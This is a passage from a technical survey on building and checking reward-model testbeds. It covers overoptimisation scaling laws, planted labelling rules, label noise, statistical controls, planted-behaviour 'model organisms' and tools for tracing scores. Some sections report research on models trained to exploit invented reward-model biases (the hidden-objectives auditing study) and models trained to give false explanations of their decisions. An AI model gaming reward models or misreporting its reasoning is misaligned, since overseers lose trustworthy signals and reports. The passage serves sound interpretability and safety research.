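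Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and tried freezing the lower layers. The best reasoning models used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a size and a direction and applies LoRA's thin matrices to the direction. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Parameters | Chat (%) | Reasoning (%) | Safety (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
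| Three large specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three small specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One large model for everything | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The reasoning specialist slightly outscored a model 175 times its size, but the comparison is uneven. Pan's models are given both answers at once, which the official RewardBench test doesn't allow, and each specialist is tested only on questions from its own field. A single model trained on all three fields scored more than 10 points lower, and averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good generalist either.

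These models are also poor stand-ins for ordinary reward models. They choose between two answers instead of giving each a score, so there is no r = w·h to trace, and the order of the answers can influence the choice. Pan tried the more conventional design, with a classification head on the hidden states, and it did worse. A left-to-right model with 0.6 billion parameters and a scoring head is better for studying how scores arise, and it still takes little compute to train.

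### What human labels leave unknown

Production reward models are supposed to capture human preferences, so human labels make a testbed more realistic. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to label answers to 10,000 instructions. They kept the 16 of 34 workers who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. Even so, a worker matched the majority verdict of three others only 66% of the time.

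The workers seemed to prefer longer answers, but nobody knows how strongly, or whether they liked the length itself or the extra information. So if a reward model trained on their labels favours length, it may have learned their preference accurately or exaggerated a mild one.

### A larger reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold reward model whose scores counted as the truth. Their work dates from 2022 and used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, but most later experiments follow its design:

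1. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scores them, and the higher-scoring answer always gets the label "better".
3. Reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, called proxies, learn from up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. The researchers choose or train for answers that a proxy scores highly, and check what the gold model makes of them.

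With human judges, the fourth step would need a huge number of new labels. With a gold model, it costs only computing time.

The gold score first rose and then fell as the researchers pushed harder on the proxy. They measured the push by d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the original language model. For best-of-N sampling, KL is log N − (N − 1)/N, and the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

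For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The score starts at zero by definition. The constant α describes how fast it rises at first, and β describes how soon it turns down. Each method has its own fitted values of α and β. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N, with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

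If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 147 answers. With about 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gold score falls to 0.75, although the chosen answers have a higher proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. That is useful for researchers with a small budget, though the comparison covered only two model sizes.

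Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher proxy scores would still have higher true scores on average, though the gain would be smaller. If the true score and the noise had equal variance, the true score would rise half as much as the proxy score on average. For the true score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse on unusual answers. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones.

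A gold model is itself a reward model, built from the same family of language models as the proxies. Gao and colleagues warned that reward models' scores are correlated, so a proxy's scores may match a gold model's more closely than they would match people's judgments. The design also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

### Later versions of the experiment

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and reproduced the rise and fall. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. Testing required the most compute, about 700 hours on A100 chips to write and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

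They also tested combining the scores of five proxies by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four proxies give an answer 2 and the fifth gives it 7. The average is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the average minus half the variance is 1. An answer that all five proxies score at 2.5 ranks below the first answer on the average but above it under the other two rules. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, best-of-N sampling with the average still led to overoptimisation, while the other two rules prevented it. Under reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only with a small drift penalty.

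The curve for reinforcement learning also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to language models trained directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. The highest of N random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so they can support a gain of only about √(log M), whatever the training method. A limit of K on the divergence separately caps the gain at about √K. The lower cap limits the gain, so the sensible value of K grows with log M. Ten times as much data justifies adding only about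 2.3 to K.

They tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic formulas fit that proxy almost equally well. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M. All these results come from selecting or reweighting answers that a language model had already written, and training a language model on the score might give different results.

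A gold model is also limited by its own training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the gold model learned to judge short stories from Reddit votes and matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled data for smaller judges, some of which gave a verdict at once while others reasoned in words first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set. But when the judges trained story-writing models, the direct judges produced the better writer in seven out of eight matched comparisons, according to the same gold model. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better writers than their later, more accurate versions did, which is another reason to keep every checkpoint.

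The gold model gives direct verdicts, so it may share preferences with the judges that also do. A smaller follow-up with a different model as the final judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the result can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

### Planting a rule

A gold model gives a researcher a ground-truth score for any answer, but how it arrives at that score is as opaque as in any other reward model. When the labels come from a planted rule, the researcher also knows why each answer received its label.

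Suppose the rule is that the longer answer in a pair wins with probability 0.8, whether or not it is correct, and that two answers of the same length have equal chances. For each question, the researcher prepares a short correct answer, a long correct answer, a short wrong answer and a long wrong answer, then labels each pair by a random draw with these probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the scores that a perfect learner would assign. A winning probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the scores of a long and a short answer should differ by log 4, or 1.39, and correctness should have no effect.

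| First answer | Second answer | First answer wins (%) | Expected score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | Short, wrong | 80 | 1.39 |
| Short, correct | Long, wrong | 20 | −1.39 |
| Long, correct | Short, correct | 80 | 1.39 |
| Long, correct | Long, wrong | 50 | 0 |

On pairs whose two responses differ in length, the lowest average loss any model can reach on new data is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Accuracy on these labels can't exceed 80%, except by luck. A model that does much better than this on its training pairs has memorised some of the random draws.

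The longer answer wins in only 80% of pairs, chosen at random, so that the gap between the two scores settles at a definite value. If the longer answer always won, the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued.

Scores can reproduce the rule exactly only when answers come in two lengths. With answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, the scores of neighbouring lengths would have to differ by 1.39, so the scores of the shortest and longest would differ by 2.77. The longest would then beat the shortest 94% of the time, not the 80% the rule requires. If lengths vary freely, the researcher can write the rule as a score instead, such as 2·log(length). An answer twice as long as the other then wins 80% of the time, and one four times as long wins 94% of the time.

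A rule can also combine several features with known weights. For example, length might add log 4 to the score and correctness log 2. The odds multiply, so a long correct answer beats a short wrong one at odds of 8 to 1, and a long wrong answer beats a short correct one at 2 to 1. An analysis of the trained model should show that length counts twice as much as correctness.

### Separating the rule from quality

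The four-answer design is useful because it makes length and correctness independent. In ordinary data they are often correlated. Suppose the correct answer is the longer one in 90% of pairs. Under the length rule, the correct answer wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A reward model that learned only correctness would therefore match 74% of the labels, and one that learned only length would match 80%. A researcher who saw a score of 76% couldn't tell what the model had learned.

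A researcher can break the link between correctness and length in two ways. One is to balance the training data so that the correct answer is the longer one in exactly half the pairs. The other is to keep the link in the training data but change it in the test data, which shows how much the model relied on length. The second approach suits studies of how reward models learn shortcuts.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. In their data, a user asks a question and suggests an answer, and the preferred reply is always the correct one. When the user's suggestion was right, they put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred reply with probability 0.8. When it was wrong, they put the phrase in front of the rejected reply with probability 0.2. If both kinds of prompt are equally common,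 80% of the replies that contain the phrase are preferred.

At test time, the researchers lowered the first probability in steps to 0.1 and raised the second to match. At the last step, 90% of the replies with the phrase were the wrong choice. The accuracy of an ordinary reward model, here a small network that reads the output of the language model BERT, fell as low as 47%. In a second experiment, the researchers filtered shoe reviews so that positive ones mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. When they changed this link in the test set, accuracy fell as low as 31%. A score that far below 50% means that the model was relying on the planted link. The 47% is weaker evidence because random scores got 49% on the same test, so a model that had learned nothing would do about as well.

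### How much noise to add

People disagree with one another and with themselves, so perfectly consistent labels are unrealistic. To test whether this matters, Dubois and colleagues simulated human labellers in two ways and compared the results with real human labels. One simulation used a single GPT-4 prompt. The other used 13 annotators built from different language models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random.

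They measured variability as how often, on average, a new label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. They also trained language models on each kind of label and looked for overoptimisation.

| Source of labels | Variability | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowdworkers | 0.35 | yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | no |

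The single prompt's labels matched human labels about as often as people's labels matched each other, but they made picking the best of 1,024 answers look much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels, reinforcement learning did better. The effect was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the flipped labels, but it also seemed to appear with flipping alone.

Overoptimisation can occur without label noise. Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels and still saw it clearly, but their proxies were mostly far smaller than the gold model, and they optimised further, to a KL of about 10, compared with about 6 for the best of 1,024 answers. Consistent labels probably delay the peak, so an experiment may stop before reaching it. This is consistent with the finding by Coste and colleagues that averaging five proxies failed under best-of-N sampling only when labels were noisy.

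In human tests, the language model trained by reinforcement learning on the simulated labels with realistic noise won 43% of comparisons with a fixed rival, slightly less than the 44% it had won before training. The one trained on the single prompt's labels won 50%. Adding noise therefore makes sense for studying what goes wrong in training, but not for building a good chatbot.

Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of labels, citing typical rates of disagreement between people. These flips were as likely for obvious pairs as for close ones. Aouad and colleagues instead drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so a pair with a score gap of 0.1 got the wrong label 48% of the time and a pair with a gap of 3 only 5%. This changed 33.6% of their labels, and the growth still followed √(log M), with a slightly looser fit. This kind of noise is probably closer to human error, since people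 are more likely to disagree when two answers are similar.

In a planted-rule testbed, drawing labels at random already adds noise, and flipping some of them afterward shrinks the expected scores. If the long answer wins 80% of the time and a quarter of the labels are then flipped, it wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time, and the expected score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The ranking stays the same, but the model needs more pairs to learn it, and anyone who forgets to account for the flips will conclude that the model learned the rule too weakly.

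### Biases that exist only in documents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted rules in a language model's training documents rather than in a reward model's labels. They made up 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes of any kind that include chocolate, and trained the language model on invented articles and reports that described these biases as real. They then used a simulated reward to train it to act on 47 of them. The model also began to act on the other five, which had appeared only in the documents.

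This experiment studies a chatbot and what it has learned about reward models. It shows that a language model can learn to write responses that would score highly under a reward model it has encountered only in text. It can't show how a reward model computes a score, because no reward model with a scoring head and these 52 biases needs to exist.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B with rank-256 LoRA adapters and released the model and its data. They used direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, had a language model count how many of the biases each answer reflected, and paired the two answers with the highest counts with the two with the lowest. Because these pairs follow a planted rule with dozens of parts, they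 could also be used to train a small reward model that actually has the invented biases.

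## Checking the testbed before drawing conclusions from it

A researcher who plants a rule in the labels knows what the reward model should have learned, but must still check that it did. Training may have failed, or the model may rank most pairs correctly using a different feature that often occurs with the one the rule uses. In either case, tracing how the model computes its scores would reveal little about the planted rule.

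### What to measure

The table uses the planted length rule, under which the longer answer wins with probability 0.8 and a long answer should score 1.39 above a short one. For other rules, the target values change but the measurements stay the same.

| Property | Measurement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen pairs | Share of held-out pairs ranked correctly | Close to 50%, or well above the 80% that random labels allow |
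| Response to the planted feature | Average score gap between long and short versions of an answer | Far from 1.39 |
| No response when the feature is absent | Average score gap between a correct and a wrong answer of equal length | Clearly different from 0 |
| Spread within a prompt | Standard deviation of the scores for one prompt's answers, half of them long | Far below 0.69 |
| Stability across seeds | How often two training runs pick the same best answer out of 16 | Close to 1 in 16 |
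| General abilities | Accuracy of a new scoring head, fitted to ordinary preferences on the trained network | Much lower than on the starting model |

To test how a reward model responds to a feature, a researcher needs pairs of answers that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows one way to make them. It had GPT-4.1-mini answer 1,000 prompts that were not in the reward models' training data, once with a keyword and once without. It then compared the average scores and counted how often the answer with the keyword scored higher. WARM, a reward model designed to be robust, gave the higher score to the answer with the keyword "AI" 96.8% of the time.

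Four other reward models, including Skywork-Reward, more often gave the higher score to the answer without the keyword. Yet when they scored a language model's own answers during best-of-N sampling, answers with the keyword scored higher on average. In ordinary answers, a keyword may come with other qualities that raise the score, so both edited and ordinary answers are worth testing. If the rule applies only in some contexts, as with a preference for chocolate in recipes, the test also needs pairs that mention chocolate outside recipes.

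These tests cover only the features a researcher thinks of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for other features by training an explainer on how a reward model's preferences respond to altered answers.

Before comparing training runs, a researcher should subtract each prompt's average score, because the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same when all of a prompt's scores shift by the same constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, instead limited this shift during training with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.

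They also found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can behave differently. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. Accuracy within each group of 25 had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on both summaries and helpfulness, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. Most researchers can vary only the fine-tuning seed, so their tests probably understate the variation.

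In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) built ten reward models from Gemma-2B-it with the same data and settings. The models gave widely different scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be harmless, because adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt doesn't change their ranking. Comparing how the models rank several answers is a better measure of whether they agree.

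### Four controls

A random scoring head shows how much accuracy is possible without any learning. The researcher draws the weights *w* at random and leaves the network unchanged. Reversing the sign of *w* reverses every ranking, so random heads average 50% accuracy. A single head can score well above or below that if the better answers tend to differ from the worse ones in the same way, for example by being longer. Scoring with a hundred random heads takes seconds on stored hidden states, and the trained head should beat nearly all of them. Random heads can also test explanation methods, because if a method finds an equally convincing pattern in a random head, the pattern doesn't come from preference training.

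For the shuffled-label control, the researcher randomly chooses which answer in each pair counts as better, in both the training and test data, and repeats the whole procedure. Test accuracy should be about 50%, and a clearly higher result suggests a leak. This control would probably have exposed both mistakes behind Kirin's withdrawn results, because mirrored copies and a fixed answer order raise accuracy even when the labels are random.

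Testing the starting model shows which preferences existed before reward training. Christian and colleagues traced differences between reward models back to the log-probabilities of the language models they were built from, so a testbed's preference may come from its starting model rather than its labels. The starting model has no scoring head, but asking it a yes-or-no question can produce a score for the same with-and-without test. If a scoring head fitted to the starting model's frozen hidden states is as accurate as the fine-tuned model, training the layers beneath the head added little accuracy.

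Length-matched pairs contain two answers of nearly equal length, so always picking the longer one is no better than guessing. A testbed that has learned a rule about something other than length should be just as accurate on these pairs.

### Is 62% accuracy good?

Suppose a testbed trained on human labels ranks 310 of 500 held-out pairs correctly (62%), while always picking the longer answer gets 300 right (60%).

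A model that guesses on 500 pairs gets 250 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 11.2. The testbed got 310 right, which is 60 pairs, or 5.4 standard deviations, above that average. Guessing would produce a result this high less than once in a million tries.

The comparison with the length rule should use only the pairs on which the two disagree, because the others favour neither. These are the pairs in which the testbed picks the shorter answer. If it gets *b* of them right and *c* wrong, then b − c = 10, and McNemar's test uses

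z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Values of z above 2 or below −2 are unlikely to arise by chance. If the testbed picks the shorter answer in 100 pairs, then b = 55, c = 45 and z = 1.0. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about a third of the time, so these results don't show that the testbed is more accurate than the length rule. At the same rate of disagreement, a researcher would need about 3,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point advantage.

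In an exact version of the test, the 2-point gap is significant at the 5% level only if the testbed picks the shorter answer in 20 pairs or fewer, in which case it would make almost the same choices as the length rule.

The testbed may still have learned something besides length. The table shows its choices in the case with 100 disagreements.

| | Picks the longer answer | Picks the shorter answer |
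|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better (300 pairs) | 255 | 45 |
| Shorter answer is better (200 pairs) | 145 | 55 |

The testbed picks the shorter answer in 27.5% of the pairs where that answer is right and 15% of the pairs where it is wrong. The difference is 3.4 standard errors, so its choices depend on more than which answer is longer. But it still picks the longer answer in most pairs where the shorter one is right, which means that length, or something correlated with it, mostly determines its choices. Length-matched pairs are a stricter test because the testbed might also respond to how much longer an answer is.

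### Evidence from language models with planted behaviours

The most detailed research on whether testbeds are realistic concerns language models that write text, not reward models. Researchers train a language model, which they call a model organism, to show a chosen behaviour, then test whether their tools can discover that behaviour.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it can be unrealistically easy to tell what a narrowly finetuned model was trained on. They ran 33 such models and their originals on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, the resulting words often indicated the training topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one of the words was "Culinary".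 An AI agent that saw these results and could query the models five times identified the broad topic or goal of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without these results did so for 39%, even with 50 queries.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking whatever the input. Removing this constant shift made the models worse at predicting their training texts, but made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts made the traces much weaker, though it sometimes weakened what the model had learned. Broad chat training left few traces or none, so a tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may fail on broadly trained ones.

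A tool can also seem to work because the behaviour was easy to discover without it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 720 fine-tuned copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden decision tree over ten facts. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95% of new cases. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

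An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without one tool's output, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the model's explanations of its decisions were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. Otherwise, gradient-based tools, which measure how strongly each fact affects the decision, improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit.

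In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training recipe affects how easily tools can find a planted behaviour when the behaviour is equally strong. They built 61 models with about 1 billion parameters each, using seven recipes to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every recipe. How easily tools could find a quirk still depended heavily on the recipe, the quirk, the source of the data and the starting model, but the order of the training data made little difference.

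Adding an equal amount of unrelated data lowered one tool's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. Training a different model on the outputs of a model with a planted behaviour had a clearer effect, reducing the same tool's average success from 41.1% to 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made with several recipes and matching the strength of the behaviour across them.

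### How to Train Your Model Organism

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes judging these models by three objectives instead of one. Its experiments also use language models with planted behaviours, not reward models.

| Objective | Measurement | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Plant the behaviour | How often it appears with its trigger and without it | Often with, rarely without |
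| Preserve general abilities | MMLU (general knowledge), MT-Bench (chat quality, graded by a language model) and tests in the model's special field | Same as the starting model |
| Keep the output natural | How often a judge can tell the model's mathematical reasoning from the starting model's | 50%, as in guessing |
| Keep the hidden states natural | Share of words that reveal the training goal, found by Minder and colleagues' method | 0% |

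The last two rows both fall under the naturalness objective. The researchers rescale every measurement of ability and naturalness so that 1 means indistinguishable from the starting model. For example, if the judge is right 76.6% of the time, the score is 2 × (1 − 0.766) = 0.47.

Testing with MMLU alone can miss damage. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, reports that models with planted behaviours mostly kept their MMLU scores but followed instructions less well. Some commenters disputed that this was damage, since several of the models were meant to play unusual characters. Both works warn that optimising such scores directly could raise them without making the models more realistic.

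Wang and colleagues applied their measurements to 80 Pando models from the car-buying task, all of which gave no explanations. Zhong and colleagues had planted rules in these models with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the desired answer. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules in the same starting model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), again requiring 95% accuracy. The table shows average scores as percentages of the starting model's.

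| Measurement | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 97 | 98 |
| MT-Bench | 86 | 94 |
| Natural reasoning | 47 | 88 |

They then tested the logit lens, which applies the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers to see which tokens score highest. The tool tended to improve most at revealing the rule in models whose MMLU and MT-Bench scores had risen most. Changes in the ability and naturalness scores explained 25% of the variation in this improvement, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained. No other tool showed as robust a link.

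Comparing the original 80 models with one another was misleading. Nearly every tool seemed to work better on more capable models, but an agent that saw only ten decisions and used no tool also did better on them, and the models' greater general ability couldn't have helped it. The likely cause was that some decision trees reduce to very simple rules, which are easier to guess and also damage a model less when planted in it. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for this, the correlations disappeared.

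They also examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, all built on OLMo-2 1B. When the logit lens was applied to the altered model alone, its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and 0.61 with MT-Bench. With so few models, these figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the MT-Bench correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.85. When the lens was applied to the difference from the starting model, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.01. Most of the link seems to come from the training method, because DPO models usually score higher than supervised ones on MMLU, MT-Bench and the logit lens. The MMLU correlation is therefore weak evidence that preserving knowledge makes a model easier to read.

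### Preference training, merging and mixing

Wang and colleagues based their training advice mainly on new versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which they planted three medical biases. One was to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. Among models that had clearly learned this bias, those trained with DPO kept 88% of the original model's medical accuracy on average, compared with 74% for those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

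But DPO needed an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. The age bias appeared in 63% of triggering cases on average with this term and only 17% without it. The reason for DPO's advantage is also unclear. Supervised fine-tuning with an added penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't reproduce it.

They also recommend merging the trained weights back towards the starting model:

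W = (1 − q) · W_start + q · W_trained

With LoRA, merging means multiplying the adapter's scale *s* by *q*. In one model, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, and it became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Medical accuracy rose as *q* fell. On average, though, merging raised the combined score for abilities and naturalness only from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, and by at most 0.005 for the other two. Only 58 of 315 merged models met the requirements for the planted behaviour, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged DPO models.

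Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, although Minder and colleagues recommend adding unrelated data. Mixing made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models picked up the chat data's formatting. The medical models had almost no readable traces even without mixing, so there was little to gain from it.

### Which lessons should apply to reward models

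A reward model should preserve the information in its hidden states that a fully trained reward model would use, but it has no chat quality or reasoning style to preserve because it writes no text. The last check in the opening table tests whether this information survives by fitting a new head to ordinary preferences on both networks. Training could plausibly damage the information, since Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning lost accuracy on unfamiliar data. It is unknown whether a testbed's MMLU score also matters.

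The lessons about experimental design should carry over because they don't depend on what kind of output a model produces. Researchers should test a planted feature both present and absent, and compare testbeds only when the feature changes their scores by similar amounts. They should also use several training recipes, and not assume that a model is easy to interpret because its rule is simple. A tool should do better than a person or AI agent who sees only some scored answers. Reward models can't explain themselves in words, so they are most like the Pando models without explanations. Only gradient-based tools helped reliably with those models.

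The advice to prefer DPO has no direct equivalent for ordinary reward models. They already learn from preference pairs, as DPO models do, so they may have DPO's advantage, but this is untested. Merging is also untested. The scoring head was trained on hidden states at *q* = 1, so a researcher who lowers *q* should probably refit the head before measuring anything.

There is a reason to expect weaker traces of narrow training in reward models. Suppose training adds the same vector *k* to every final hidden state. Then

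w·(h_better + k) − w·(h_worse + k) = w·(h_better − h_worse)

A constant shift in the last layer changes both answers' rewards equally, so it cancels in the comparison and can't lower the reward model's loss. A language model, by contrast, can lower its loss by always making the training topic more likely. This argument is incomplete because a constant shift in an earlier layer can change the two rewards differently.

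The OLMo models only partly fit this expectation. In the cake-baking models, 22% to 25% of the decoded words were relevant after training on invented documents, compared with about 0.1% or less after DPO. But one DPO model with the Italian-food quirk reached 5.5%, the highest in its group.

Testing a reward model for such traces takes little compute. The researcher runs it and its starting model on the same unrelated texts, averages the differences between their hidden states at a middle layer, and uses the starting model's output layer to translate the average into words. A newer method, *Diff Mining* (2026), compares the two models' next-token logits, but a reward model with only a scoring head doesn't produce these. If the planted feature appears among the words, the testbed may be easier to analyse than a reward model trained on broad data. The researcher could then add ordinary preference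 pairs to the training data, retrain, and check whether the tool still finds the feature.

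## Tracing how a reward model computes its score

Once a testbed has passed these checks, a researcher can look for the parts of the network that produce its preference. The last step computes the score as r = w·h + b, so most tools measure how far some part of the hidden state points along *w*.

### Splitting a score into contributions

Each layer of a language model has two components. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. Each component adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The final hidden state is therefore a sum of the last token's initial vector *e*, the attention outputs a₁ to a_L and the MLP outputs m₁ to m_L, where L is the number of layers:

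h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Multiplying both sides by *w* splits the score in the same way:

r = w·e + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·a_L + w·m_L + b

Each term is one component's contribution. Most models rescale the total just before the scoring head, by a factor that differs from answer to answer. The contributions add up to the real score only if the researcher rescales every term by that answer's factor.

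Stopping the sum after a given layer gives the score the model would produce if the network ended there. For a preference pair, the researcher does this for both answers and tracks the difference between their scores from layer to layer.

Suppose a network has three components and a hidden state with two entries. The initial vector and *b* are zero, and w = (1, 0), so only the first entry affects the score. Component 3 copies the second entry into the first.

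| Component | Output, better answer | Output, worse answer | Contribution to the gap | Gap so far | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 2.0) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0) | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | (2.0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The better answer scores 0.2 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.7 and the worse one 1.2. Component 3 accounts for the whole gap of 1.5, because the other two components add the same total to both scores.

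The last column comes from activation patching. The researcher runs the network on the better answer, replaces one component's output with the output that component gave on the worse answer, lets the later components recompute, and records how far the score falls. When component 1's output is replaced, component 3 copies 0.5 instead of 2.0, and the score falls by 1.6 to 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1.

Component 1 contributes almost nothing directly, but the preference depends on it because it supplies the information that component 3 turns into a score. The swap effects add up to 3.0, twice the real gap, because swapping either component 1 or component 3 removes the same information. We can use contributions to find where the score enters the direction *w*, and swaps to find which components it depends on.

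### What reward-lens found in two released models

The reward-lens library, released in April 2026, provides these tools for reward models. Nadaf tried it on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. Both models have 32 layers with two components per layer, or 64 components in total.

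The first measurement was the fraction of the network's depth at which the gap between two answers' scores reaches half its final size.

| Type of pair | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

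In Skywork, the gap forms in about the 29th layer for every type of pair. Earlier layers may already contain the information, because the projection detects a preference only once it lies along *w*. In the three-component example, the gap stays at 0.1 or less until the last step, although component 1 already distinguishes the two answers. The heads that Liu and colleagues fitted to middle layers also show that useful information can be present much earlier.

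ArmoRM's depths vary more from pair to pair, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for Skywork. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's prompt-dependent mix of 19 scoring directions. However, the library projects onto the plain average of these directions, which is not the direction ArmoRM uses for any given prompt. The depths also increase in exactly the same order as the final gaps, from 0.64 for the smallest gap to 0.78 for the largest. When the final gap is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer can reach half of it, so at least part of ArmoRM's extra variation may be noise.

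The contributions were more uniform. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models. In Skywork, the two or three MLPs before it ranked in the top ten almost as often.

### Do contributions predict the effect of a swap?

Nadaf then swapped each of the 64 components in turn and compared the effects with the contributions. The table shows the rank correlation between the sizes of the effects and the sizes of the contributions, which would be 1 if both methods ranked the components in the same order.

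| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

This test used only one preference pair for each type and model, six in all, probably because swapping all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair. Computing the contributions takes about 10 seconds.

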